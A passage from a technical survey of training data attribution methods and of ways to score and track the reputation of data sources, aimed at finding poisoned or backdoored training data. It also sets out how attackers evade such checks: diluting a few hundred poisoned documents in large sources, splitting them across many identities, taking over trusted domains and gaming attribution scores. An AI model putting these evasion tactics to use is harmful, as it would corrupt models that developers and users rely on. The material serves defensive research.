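TracIn applies the same idea to the training process instead of the finished model. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, began with an ideal score: add up how much the loss on a test example falls each time training uses a particular document. If the steps are small, each fall is roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Nobody wants to replay every step, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

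TracIn(z, q) = Σ_t η_t ∇L(q, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here *z* is the training document, *q* is the test example and *t* runs over the checkpoints. A positive score means the document reduced the loss on *q*, so the sign is the opposite of the influence function's for the same loss.

TracIn's ideal scores add up to the total fall in loss over training, much as Shapley values add up to the total performance. TracIn also handles duplicated poisoned examples better than leave-one-out tests, because both copies affected the model during training and can each get a score.

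Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on an image data set in which they had mislabeled 10% of the examples. They scored each example's influence on its own loss, since a wrong label is usually an outlier that the model can learn only from that example. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for an influence function restricted to the last layer. On a small digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, because the gradients were small by the end. Many later methods still use only the final checkpoint to save computing.

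### TRAK and random projections

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network near its final parameters with a linear model, a logistic regression that uses each example's gradient as its features. This reduces the problem to one statisticians already know how to solve, because good leave-one-out formulas for logistic regression have existed since 1981.

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK compresses it to a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which TRAK uses to compute its score. The score depends on the similarity between the compressed gradients of the training example and the test example, corrected for the other training data, and on 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the training example's correct label. A training example whose label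 the model already predicts with near certainty therefore gets a score near zero.

Compressing gradients too much makes the ranking of training examples less accurate. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK identified the most helpful training example in 68% of cases when each gradient was compressed to 1,350 numbers, 44% with 900 and 26% with 450. The linear approximation alone did less harm, keeping about 75% to 80% of the most influential examples on the list.

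Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score, now a widely used test of accuracy. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the influence scores of the documents in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. This tests whether the influence scores predict the effects of retraining, rather than whether the top documents look relevant. On standard image and language tasks, TRAK scored much better than earlier influence functions.

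### Scores from the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Some attribution methods compare the activations for a training document with those for a test example, and treat the document as influential if the two are similar. These methods need no gradients. But two similar documents can have opposite effects on a model, for example if one answers a question correctly and the other incorrectly.

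Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine activations with influence functions. A developer who wants to know why a model has become sycophantic would normally have to choose one sycophantic reply and attribute that. The scores then tend to favor documents that share its wording. Concept Influence instead uses a direction *v* in the model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, which a simple classifier trained on activations can supply. If a(x) is the activation for a test input x, the behavior measure is v · a(x). With the same signs as in the ordinary influence function, the score for a document z is

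I_v(z) = −∇_θ(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θ L(z)

Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions in four steps:

1. Drop the Hessian, as gradient similarity does.
2. Ignore how differently the parameters affect the activations for different inputs. The test input then disappears from the formula, and the score becomes −v · ∇_a L(z), where ∇_a L is the gradient with respect to the activations.
3. Notice that −∇_a L(z) points toward activations that would make the training answer more likely. Replace it with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would have given by itself. The team calls the result Projection Difference.
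4. Leave out the model's own answer, so that only v · a(z) remains. This is the Vector Filter.

These steps explain why the low-compute scores might work, but they don't bound the error. Because of the fourth step, a document can score highly under the Vector Filter even if the model already writes that way, in which case training on it would change little.

The team fine-tuned models on four data sets in which half of the examples were harmless and the other half contained things like bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model judge how "evil" the retrained models were. In the main model, Concept Influence worked best on all four data sets, and the versions that need less compute often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. However, the method requires the developer to know in advance which concept to look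 for.

### The wrong question or a bad approximation

These families of methods often disagree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five data sets. Rankings from different families had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text-similarity methods was negligible. Even plain gradient scores and Hessian-based scores had almost no rank correlation across whole sets of documents, although one type of score could often be used to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Those predictions used a rule fitted separately for each test example, so they could succeed even when one ranking was the reverse of the other. A developer who relied on a reversed ranking would mistake the worst sources for the best.

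It is tempting to blame such disagreements on poor approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many of them have a different cause, which is that the methods estimate different things. An influence score has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen the behavior to measure, the change to make to the data and the training process that turns this change into a new model. Influence is then the expected difference in behavior between the new model and the original. Li and colleagues describe the main methods like this:

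| Method | Behavior measured | Change to the data | Assumed training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | An output for the test example | Add an artificial loss for the document | One small update |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the test example | Give the document more weight | One small update |
| TracIn and its relatives | Loss on the test example | Give the document more weight | Effects added up over training |
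| Influence functions | Loss on the test example | Give the document slightly more weight | Adjust to a nearby optimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any behavior | Remove the document | Retrain |

If two methods differ in any of these choices, they can give different rankings even when calculated exactly. Li and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for them to calculate everything accurately. The ranking for one small update was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking for adjusting to a new optimum. Once they fixed all three choices, the remaining disagreement was approximation error, which grew with the size of the change to the model.

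The two problems need different remedies. When two sources contain the same poison, a leave-one-out value of zero is correct for each, and a better approximation would also give zero. The developer has to estimate the effect of removing both. If that estimate is half the real effect, the developer is measuring the right thing but needs a better approximation.

The choice of behavior measure made a large difference when Li and colleagues used trusted examples to find mislabeled images in a set where 20% of the labels were wrong. TracIn's AUPRC, which measures how well a ranking puts the mislabeled images first, was 0.35 when the behavior measure was the loss on the trusted examples and 0.60 when it was the model's raw score for the correct label. The same change lowered the AUPRC of a LiSSA-based influence function from 0.54 to 0.42. Activation similarity, which ignores the labels, did about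 as well as chance.

They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. Measures based on the answer detected the wrong answers well, with an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, compared with only 0.11 to 0.13 for the loss on the explanation. The loss on the explanation worked better for mismatched explanations. In their backdoor experiment, the best measure also varied between methods. A developer who uses the average loss on a whole reply, a common default, can therefore miss bad data that the same method would have found with a more specific measure.

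### Why ordinary scores come out too small

Influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces this to the Hessian, the curvature of the loss. The ordinary formula computes it from all the data, including the removed document. Without that document the loss is flatter, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. The error is small when there are many more documents than parameters, but becomes large when the numbers are similar or there are more parameters than documents.

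The correction uses the curvature of the remaining data. For logistic regression and similar models, it multiplies the ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the document's leverage, meaning its share of the curvature in the direction it moves the model's parameters. In the two-parameter example, every document has a leverage of one half, so the factor is 2 and the corrected estimates are −0.5 and −1, exactly what retraining gave.

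Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five datasets of images, sounds and emails, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The corrected scores were close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary scores were usually too small. The ordinary scores also understated the effect of removing a picture of a car that had been added with the label "truck". The correction differs between documents, so it can change their ranking as well as the size of their scores. Poisoned documents are often unusual, and unusual documents tend to have high leverage.

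All of these tests used logistic regression on fixed features, where the loss has a single minimum. The correction also treats documents one at a time, and its guarantee requires that they overlap little. Suppose ten documents with the same input determine a parameter, and five of them come from one source and have the same error. The ordinary scores add up to 50% of the real effect of removing the source, and the corrected scores to only 56%. A backdoor could be an extreme case, since the poisoned documents may be nearly all the evidence about the trigger.

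### Errors that build up during training

TracIn and related methods don't need the model to reach a minimum, but they have other problems. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a method related to TracIn that also estimates how later training strengthens or weakens a document's effect. They checked its scores by replaying training with a document left out of one update and everything else unchanged.

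The largest error they could correct came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing formulas assume that each update is simply the gradient times a step size. Most developers of modern models instead use AdamW, which averages gradients over recent steps and rescales the update for each parameter separately. When the team rewrote the formula for AdamW, the rank correlation with the replayed results rose in every setting. These are some of their results:

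| Model and data | Step size | Formula for simple updates | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The improvement in the first row is sixfold, but the corrected score is still almost useless. Larger steps increase the remaining error because they take the model further from the point where the linear approximation is accurate. The error also builds up with every later step, so the scores are least reliable for documents the model saw early in training. Scores for two equally harmful sources could therefore differ in reliability just because the developer used their data at different times.

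Scores that estimate influence only a few steps ahead were much more accurate. When Deng and colleagues used such scores to choose training data during the run, the resulting models matched or outperformed models trained on data chosen after a full run. The best number of steps to look ahead grew as the step size shrank, from 5 to 25 in their digit experiments. A developer can use these scores to choose the next batch, but not to detect harm that appears only much later.

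## Turning document scores into a score for a source

Attribution methods score documents, but developers usually buy, crawl or block data by source. If a website supplied a million documents, the developer has to combine a million influence scores before deciding how to treat the site. A rule for combining scores that works well when a source's data is uniformly bad can miss a few hundred poisoned documents in an otherwise good source.

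### Sum, mean and upper tail

Suppose a higher behavior measure B means worse behavior, so a positive influence score I(i) marks document *i* as harmful. For a source with *m* documents in a training set of N, the developer could use:

- **The sum**, Σ I(i). Removing the whole source should change B by about −(1/N) Σ I(i).
- **The mean**, (1/m) Σ I(i). This describes the source's average document, so the developer can compare a small blog with a large archive.
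- **The upper tail**, such as the number of documents above a high threshold. This depends only on the source's worst documents.

The sum and the mean of document scores can rank sources differently. An archive of a million documents scoring 0.01 each has a sum of 10,000, while a vendor's 1,000 documents scoring 2 each have a sum of 2,000. Removing the archive would help the current model more, but the vendor's next thousand documents are more worrying than the archive's.

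The influence function multiplies every document's gradient by the same inverse Hessian, so the estimated effect of removing a group of documents is exactly the sum of the estimates for its members. The real effects may not add up this way, because documents in the same source can duplicate, reinforce or cancel each other.

### How far the sum can be trusted

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sum of influence scores on logistic regression models. For each of five data sets, they constructed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Most groups contained examples that were similar or strongly affected the same test example, because removing such groups should change the model a lot and make the approximation fail. When they retrained without each group, the sums ranked the groups' effects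 well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were often far from the real effects in size.

Most of the sums were too small because the formula includes the curvature of the data being removed, the same reason Rubinstein and Hopkins later gave for single documents. If a source contains *k* identical documents, each with leverage *h*, the corrected estimate is the sum divided by 1 − *kh*, where *kh* is the source's share of the curvature in the relevant direction. With a 10% share, the real effect is about 1.1 times the sum. With a 99% share, which a source could have if it supplies nearly all the documents containing some trigger, the effect is 100 times the sum. Koh and colleagues used artificial data to construct groups whose sums barely correlated with a more accurate estimate, and others whose sums had the wrong sign.

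They also tested real sources, the crowdworkers who wrote the second sentence of each pair in a large data set of sentence pairs. The summed scores for each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of retraining without those examples. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Workers who improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others, so a developer may need several scores per source, one for each behavior.

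In another data set, the sources were rules that automatically labeled text about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence rose with the number of examples it labeled, but not with its accuracy. This is partly because each rule gave only one label, so removing it changed the balance of labels. A source's influence can therefore reflect something other than the quality of its data.

### Documents with overlapping effects

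The underestimate was not reliable for harmful groups, meaning those whose removal lowered the test loss. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an error that makes the sum too large for such groups. Suppose one parameter is 1 too high, and the loss on a trusted example is half the squared error, or 0.5. Two copies of a bad document each pushed the parameter up by 0.5. The slope of the loss is 1, so the influence function estimates that removing each copy will lower the loss by 0.5, or 1.0 for both. But removing both can lower the loss by at most 0.5, because the loss cannot go below zero.

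The sum fails here because it treats the loss as a straight line. Heo and colleagues add a term for its curvature:

change in B ≈ −(1/N) Σ_i I(i) + (1/2N²) Σ_i Σ_j u_iᵀ H_B u_j

Here u_i = H⁻¹∇L(z_i) is the parameter movement associated with document *i*, and H_B is the Hessian of the behavior measure. The double sum covers every pair of documents in the source, including each document paired with itself. A pair usually contributes a positive amount if both documents move the model in similar ways. In the example, the extra term is 0.5, so the estimated change is −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is correct. The software can add up all the movements first and multiply once, instead of visiting every pair.

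The team tested this on six combinations of data set and model, using groups of very similar examples. In all six, their estimate tracked the effects of retraining better than the ordinary sum did, with a rank correlation up to 0.67 higher. The ordinary sum's correlation was near zero in the harder cases, and summing TRAK or TracIn scores did about as well as the ordinary sum. These results are much less encouraging for summing than the earlier ones for logistic regression.

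They also used the scores to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, picking 13,534 examples from about 270,000 for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the best individual scores gave an average test score of 57.31, compared with 63.00 for random examples. Accounting for overlap between examples raised the average to 66.85. The experiment tested how to select useful data, not how to blame sources, but it shows that documents with high individual scores can make a poor collection.

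### Documents with opposing effects

A source whose document scores sum to nearly zero might have almost no effect, or it might contain large harmful and helpful effects that cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measured the spread of scores within randomly chosen groups for three image classifiers. Groups with a wider spread tended to have larger errors in their sums. The team then split each group into two clusters of similar gradients and corrected each cluster's contribution separately. On a task of telling dogs from fish, this raised the share of variation their estimates explained to 0.945, from 0.891 with a single correction for the whole group. They checked the estimates against the proximal response rather than against retrained models.

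The mean can be just as uninformative. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) assembled groups of machine-generated documents that had nearly the same average effect when the documents were tested one at a time. When they trained language models on whole groups, the effects varied much more. They had matched the averages by design, so the mean would probably be more informative for ordinary sources.

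Their remedy is to measure how much the gradients within a group differ. This diversity had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with the gap between the average and the real effect. When there was only enough compute to test 20% of the groups by training on them, choosing the most diverse groups recovered 75% of the top tenth of groups, compared with 20% for a random choice. Measuring diversity with a tenth of each group's gradients still recovered 69%. A developer could use the same measure to decide which sources need a real training test.

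### Scoring a whole source at once

The sum of influence function scores over a group of documents depends only on the sum of the documents' gradients, which can be computed for a batch without finding each gradient separately. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, and reported speedups of up to 10 to 50 times. *TiKMiX* (2025) similarly accumulates gradients to score an entire domain of pretraining data.

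How well group scores work depends on how the groups are formed and how large they are. When Ley and colleagues grouped images at random in sets of 64, the highest-scoring groups were about half helpful and half harmful images. When they grouped images with similar gradients instead, every image in the top group was helpful. In a test on text, they removed the half of the training data with the lowest TracIn scores, and accuracy was 84.2% when they scored groups of 1,024 and 64.8% when they scored examples individually. But large groups were bad for finding mislabeled digits. On a scale where chance is 0.5, TracIn scored 0.637 with individual images, 0.642 with groups of 64 and only 0.529 with groups of 256.

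The mixture of documents in a real source may be more like that of one of the random groups. Scoring the whole source in one pass also discards the individual document scores, so the developer can compute their sum and mean but not their upper tail.

### Where grouping helps

Grouping is most useful when scores for individual documents are noisy but the whole source has the same problem. One example is Rosser and Lee's experiment on emergent misalignment, published in July 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 documents of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 benign conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. They then ranked the documents with several methods. For each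 ranking, they removed the top half and retrained.

| How they chose the 6,000 documents to remove | Misaligned answers | Finance removed | Benign removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 | 2,981 |
| EK-FAC influence | 12.15% | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Activation similarity | 6.14% | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 2.65% | 4,583 | 1,417 |
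| Language model reading each document | 0.00% | 5,837 | 163 |
| Known source | 0.00% | 6,000 | 0 |

EK-FAC filtered individual documents only slightly better than random removal, and it left 1,751 finance documents in the training set. But the top half of its ranking contained 71% of the finance documents and 29% of the benign ones. If the scores were unrelated to the source, each figure would be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. A developer comparing the two sources could easily identify the finance data, even from a sample of 100 documents from each. Rosser and Lee did not make this comparison; it is an inference from their counts. Removing the whole finance source eliminated the misaligned answers.

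This case is easy because the two sources are equal in size, one is bad throughout, and the behavior to measure is known. The language model that read the documents did almost as well as the source labels, because risky financial advice is easy to recognize. Scoring by source would help more with data like that in *Phantom Transfer*, where the documents looked harmless. The same authors also had little success filtering out most ordinary behaviors, such as a tendency to use bold type.

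A high score for a source also doesn't prove that its data caused the behavior. Filtering with EK-FAC removed more finance documents than filtering with activation similarity but reduced misalignment less, so even the number of correctly chosen documents was a poor guide to the effect. The retraining run without the finance data is much stronger evidence of causation.

### Where grouping hides the poison

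Now suppose a source has a million documents and only 250 are poisoned. The clean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned scores follow the same curve shifted up by 5. The poison raises the source's mean by

250 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.00125

The standard error of the mean, which is how much it typically varies by chance, is 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, so the shift is only 1.25 standard errors. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean sources would flag this source about 35% of the time.

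Counting the documents that score above 4 works far better. A clean source of this size would have about 32. About 84% of the poisoned documents also pass the threshold, which brings the total to about 242. The advantage depends on the size of the source:

| Documents in source | Poisoned | Shift in mean, in standard errors | Documents above 4 | Number expected if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 12.5 | 211 | 0.3 |
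| 1,000,000 | 250 | 1.25 | 242 | 32 |
| 100,000,000 | 250 | 0.125 | 3,377 | 3,167 |

For a fixed number of poisoned documents, the shift measured in standard errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the source's size. A few hundred poisoned documents are therefore easy to hide in a large, mostly clean source. They may still be effective there, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share.

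Real influence scores have heavier tails than a bell curve, so more clean documents get extreme scores. If the clean scores followed Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, about 3,080 clean documents in a million would score above 4. The poison would raise the count to about 3,310, but honest sources could easily differ by that much. The developer should therefore set the threshold using real scores from comparable trusted sources, and accept that they may not detect this amount of poison from the tail.

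The mean is still worth computing, because it can detect a slight flaw in every document. If all million documents scored 0.01 higher, the mean would rise by 10 standard errors, while the number of documents scoring above 4 would only go from about 32 to 33. This calculation assumes the documents are independent. Documents from one website often share a template or a topic, and an average correlation of just 0.0001 between their scores would make the standard error ten times larger, so the same shift would be only one standard error.

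### What counts as one source

Matlin and colleagues recommend scoring data at the level where the developer can act on it. If the developer must accept or reject a vendor's delivery as a whole, the vendor's score is enough, but if they can drop individual contractors' work, they should score the contractors too.

A web domain is easy to record and block, but a large platform may host millions of unrelated authors, whose posts can dilute the effect of poisoned documents on the domain's average score. Scoring each account separately can undo this dilution. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one account with 1,000 posts, that account's mean score would be 1.25, about 40 standard errors above normal.

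Small groups have the opposite problem. Suppose 250 accounts each posted one poisoned document and three clean ones. Each account's expected mean would still be 1.25, but with four documents this is only 2.5 standard errors. Among 250,000 honest accounts of the same size, about 1,550 would score at least that high by chance. An attacker can cause this deliberately by splitting one source into many.

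Crawl date matters when a source changes. A site that was reliable for years may be hacked or sold, and a single score for all its documents would obscure problems with the newer ones. Scoring each crawl separately would show when the change happened and let the developer keep the earlier data. The same approach works for a vendor that changes its subcontractors or starts using a different model to generate text.

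A developer who keeps each document's score and provenance can group the same scores by domain, account, vendor or date with little extra computing, so they don't have to settle on one definition of a source before computing the scores. But the more groupings they try, the more harmless sources will look bad by chance, so a suspicious group needs a fresh test before the developer acts on it.

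## Updating a source's reputation over time, and how sources can game it

To turn a source's scores into a reputation, the developer has to decide how much a bad score should lower trust in the source and how quickly the source can regain that trust.

Most of the tested rules come from federated learning, in which many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants, who train it on their own data and return the changed parameters. The server averages these into the next model. The participants resemble data sources, but they can send back any parameters they like, whereas a website or vendor can supply only data. A federated system may also run hundreds of rounds, which gives the server a long record for each participant. The developer of a large language model may complete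 only a few big training runs a year, so it would have far less evidence for judging each source.

### Rules for raising and lowering reputation

Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, describe a system called FPP with a simple penalty-and-recovery rule. Every participant starts with a reputation *r* of 1. After each round, some participants measure the new model's loss on their own data. If the average is more than 1.25 times the loss of the last approved model, the server goes back to that model and penalizes everyone who trained in the round. Otherwise, it raises their reputations:

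- After a bad round, r becomes 0.85 × r.
- After a good round, r becomes 1.2 × r, up to a maximum of 1.

The server is more likely to select participants with higher reputations for later rounds. In tests with 11 honest participants and one that sent random noise or reversed updates, the attacker's reputation ended near 0.05, while the others' reputations stayed at 0.85 or above.

That attacker never behaved well. If a participant attacked only every other round, its reputation would never fall below 0.85, because a single good round cancels a penalty (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02).

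A harsher penalty helps less than one might expect. Suppose a bad round halves a source's reputation and each good round raises it by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. After *n* good rounds, the reputation is 0.5 × 1.05ⁿ, which first reaches the maximum at n = 15. The source could therefore poison one delivery in 16 and have full trust each time it did. Its average reputation would be 0.74, but the lost trust would affect only its harmless deliveries.

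Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, add and subtract instead of multiplying. Participants start at 0.5, gain 0.05 for a good round and lose 0.15 for a bad one. The last column below gives the share of bad rounds above which a participant's reputation declines in the long run, assuming the server recognizes every bad round:

| Rule | Start | Good round | Bad round | Bad rounds tolerated |
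|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPP | 1 | × 1.2 | × 0.85 | 53% |
| FLARE | 0.5 | + 0.05 | − 0.15 | 25% |
| Halving example | 1 | × 1.05 | × 0.5 | 7% |

Another common rule is a weighted average of past scores:

R_new = β R_old + (1 − β) s

Here *s* is the latest score, between 0 and 1, and β is the weight on the past. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) uses 0.95 as its base value for β. At that value, a source with a perfect record that suddenly scored 0 every time would take 14 rounds to fall below 0.5. With β = 0.8 it would take four, but one unlucky score of 0 would then lower an honest source's reputation by 20% instead of 5%. No choice of β does much about rare attacks, because a source that scores 0 once in every 16 rounds and 1 otherwise has an average reputation of 0.94.

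Bouchiha and Blanc also keep a longer-term reputation that changes faster after low scores than after high ones. Past reputation counts more for participants who have completed more tasks. This protects honest, experienced participants from an occasional low score, but it also slows the drop in reputation when an experienced participant turns malicious.

### Tests with attackers that hide or bide their time

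Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, simulated a worker that behaved well for six tasks and then trained on bad data with a probability of 0.8. If reputation were the share of tasks that went well, it would take about ten more tasks to fall to one half. The team's rule gives recent tasks more weight, and the worker's reputation at first fell faster under it than under two older rules. One of the older rules caught up and lowered the reputation faster after 12 rounds, but it took little account of a worker's good history, so it would also punish honest workers harshly for occasional mistakes.

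In this simulation, the server already knew which rounds were bad. For real use, Kang and colleagues suggested detectors such as RONI, the spam filter defense that could not tell targeted poison from ordinary spam. If reputation were based on RONI, a source's reputation would rise each time its targeted poison passed RONI's check.

Younesi and colleagues tested attackers that behaved well in 70% of rounds. Detection F1 scores, which combine the share of accusations that are correct with the share of attackers caught and are 1 at best, ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 on three image data sets. But under the update rule, a source's reputation falls on average only if it misbehaves in more than 25% of rounds. These attackers misbehaved in 30%, so the rule alone would lower their reputation by an average of 0.01 per round. It would raise the reputation of an attacker that misbehaved in 20% of rounds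 by the same amount. The experiment did not test such an attacker, though the full system's other checks might still catch it.

Attackers did better by imitating honest sources than by waiting before they attacked. When colluding attackers copied the statistical pattern of honest updates, the F1 score fell to 0.29 on one set of photographs and 0.23 on pictures of house numbers, but stayed at 0.86 on handwritten digits.

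Bouchiha and Blanc measured how often various defenses caught six attackers among 20 participants, then simulated the resulting reputations. DeepSight flagged nobody, so the attackers ended with a reputation of 0.76, compared with 0.97 for honest participants. AutoDFL comes closer to judging sources by outcome, because it checks whether their updates improve the model's accuracy and loss. It caught backdoor attackers only 49% of the time on clothing images spread unevenly among participants, and they ended at 0.42, compared with 0.77 for honest participants. The paper's discussion gives malicious reputations of up to about 0.85 under AutoDFL, but the highest in its table of results is 0.42. Under Bouchiha and Blanc's own defense, which compares updates with one another, attackers ended at about 0.1 or below.

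AutoDFL's weakness matters most for training data. A backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged, so a source can earn trust by delivering data that contains one. Changing the update rule cannot fix this if the score it uses is wrong.

### Returning under a new name

A source with a bad reputation may be able to escape it by rejoining under a new identity. In FPP, an attacker with a reputation of 0.05 would need 17 good rounds to get back to 1, but a new participant starts at 1. FLARE starts newcomers at 0.5 and assumes that participants cannot forge identities, which is reasonable for contracted vendors but not for websites.

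*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) gives newcomers a reputation of 0, so participants can't improve their reputation by rejoining under a new name. The server randomly discards some updates from participants with low reputations, which gives them a reason to earn a higher one. However, reputation cannot stay below 0, so a participant already at 0 has nothing to lose by attacking.

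Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with game theory. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

If names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except those who have just broken the rules, and no one gains by cheating. But a cheater who can easily change names can come back as a newcomer. Veterans can prevent this by treating newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues", so that a cheater loses as much by starting over as they gained by cheating. They proved that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement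 produces substantially more cooperation than this one, so some unfairness to honest newcomers is unavoidable when names are easy to change.

For training data, dues could mean giving a new source's first deliveries less weight or testing them more strictly. The delay in trusting a new source would matter little to a vendor with a long contract, but it would make new websites less useful for learning about recent events.

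Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to make it harder to start over under a new name. The first is an entry fee, which makes starting over expensive but also excludes honest people who cannot pay. A data vendor could leave a deposit, but the owner of a personal blog is unlikely to pay to have it included in a training set. The second is an identifier that each person can get only once per community, from an issuer who does not reveal the person's real name. This could work for contractors or user accounts, but it would be harder to use on the open web, where one person can register any number of domains and nobody has to apply to be crawled.

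### Many identities and borrowed trust

An attacker can also split poisoned documents among many source names, leaving too little data under each for a reliable score. Starting every new source at zero trust helps only if the developer excludes new sources altogether, because many small contributions can still add up. Limiting new sources to 0.1% of a billion documents would still allow a million documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for their gibberish backdoor.

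An attacker can avoid the wait to build a reputation by taking over a source that already has a good one. They might hack a respected website, buy it, or register its domain after the owner lets it expire. Younesi and colleagues update reputations continually, partly because a reliable participant can become compromised, but their rule still starts from the trust the source earned before the takeover.

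Friedman and Resnick cite economic models by Tadelis in which people can sell their names, and the prospect of a sale gives them a reason to behave well until they leave. But if names can be sold, an attacker could buy a good reputation instead of earning one.

The system of Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues divides all reputations by the highest one whenever that exceeds 1, so participants who stop contributing gradually lose reputation. This would make an abandoned domain less valuable to an attacker, but it wouldn't protect against an active site that was recently hacked. For that, the developer would have to watch for signs such as a change of owner or a sudden change in content, and treat later material as if it came from a new source.

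### Limiting harm to what a source has earned

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe a rule that makes attackers pay for harm in advance. They designed this "influence limiter" for websites that recommend things such as films or articles based on users' ratings. For each rating, the site records how much it changed the prediction for another user. Once that user rates the item, the site can tell whether the change made the prediction better or worse. It then scales down the rater's influence so that the next rating can do only a limited amount of harm:

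maximum harm = past net benefit + c/n

Here *c* is the total damage the site is willing to accept from an attacker, and *n* is the number of identities the attacker might use. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, a newcomer can do at most 0.001 units of damage. Someone whose ratings have reduced errors by 0.4 can do up to 0.401, but the net damage is still only 0.001. Together, the attacker's thousand identities can do at most 1 unit of net damage. Earning trust first no longer helps, because the attacker has to provide as much benefit as the harm it later causes. Under the earlier halving rule, by contrast, 15 slightly useful deliveries restore full trust however much damage the bad one did.

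The limiter also gives honest newcomers almost no influence at first. If each useful rating can double a rater's allowed influence, a rater who starts at 0.001 needs ten useful ratings to reach 1, and one who starts at a millionth needs 20. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that in the worst case no system with the same protection can avoid a loss of that order. The loss grows without limit as *n* does, so no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited identities.

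Applying the limiter to training data would be difficult. A recommender system calculates its predictions from ratings, so the site's operator can scale down a rating and calculate the most harm it could still do. A developer cannot do this for a document, especially when a few hundred documents together can have an effect that none would have alone. A source may also help with one behavior and harm another. If it improved the model's mathematics, it is not obvious how much insecure code it should be allowed to cause in return.

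The bound also covers only immediate damage. Resnick and Sami acknowledged that an attacker could submit ratings that mislead later predictions, but left this problem to future work. Similarly, harm that stays hidden until a trigger appears would not count against a source when the developer sets its limit. The principle still helps with obvious harm, because a developer can let a source's share of the training data grow with its measured benefit instead of its age.

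### Manipulating the scores themselves

A source can also try to raise its score without becoming more useful. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, trained image classifiers with ten participants and scored each participant with a version of the Shapley value for federated learning. The participant with the lowest score then altered its contributions to gain credit. Across nine combinations of data set and model, it rose to between second and seventh place. In the most successful case, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the model's accuracy changed only from 76.75% to 77.59%. The shares of most honest participants fell. A standard defense that removes unusual updates was worse than random guessing at finding the attacker.

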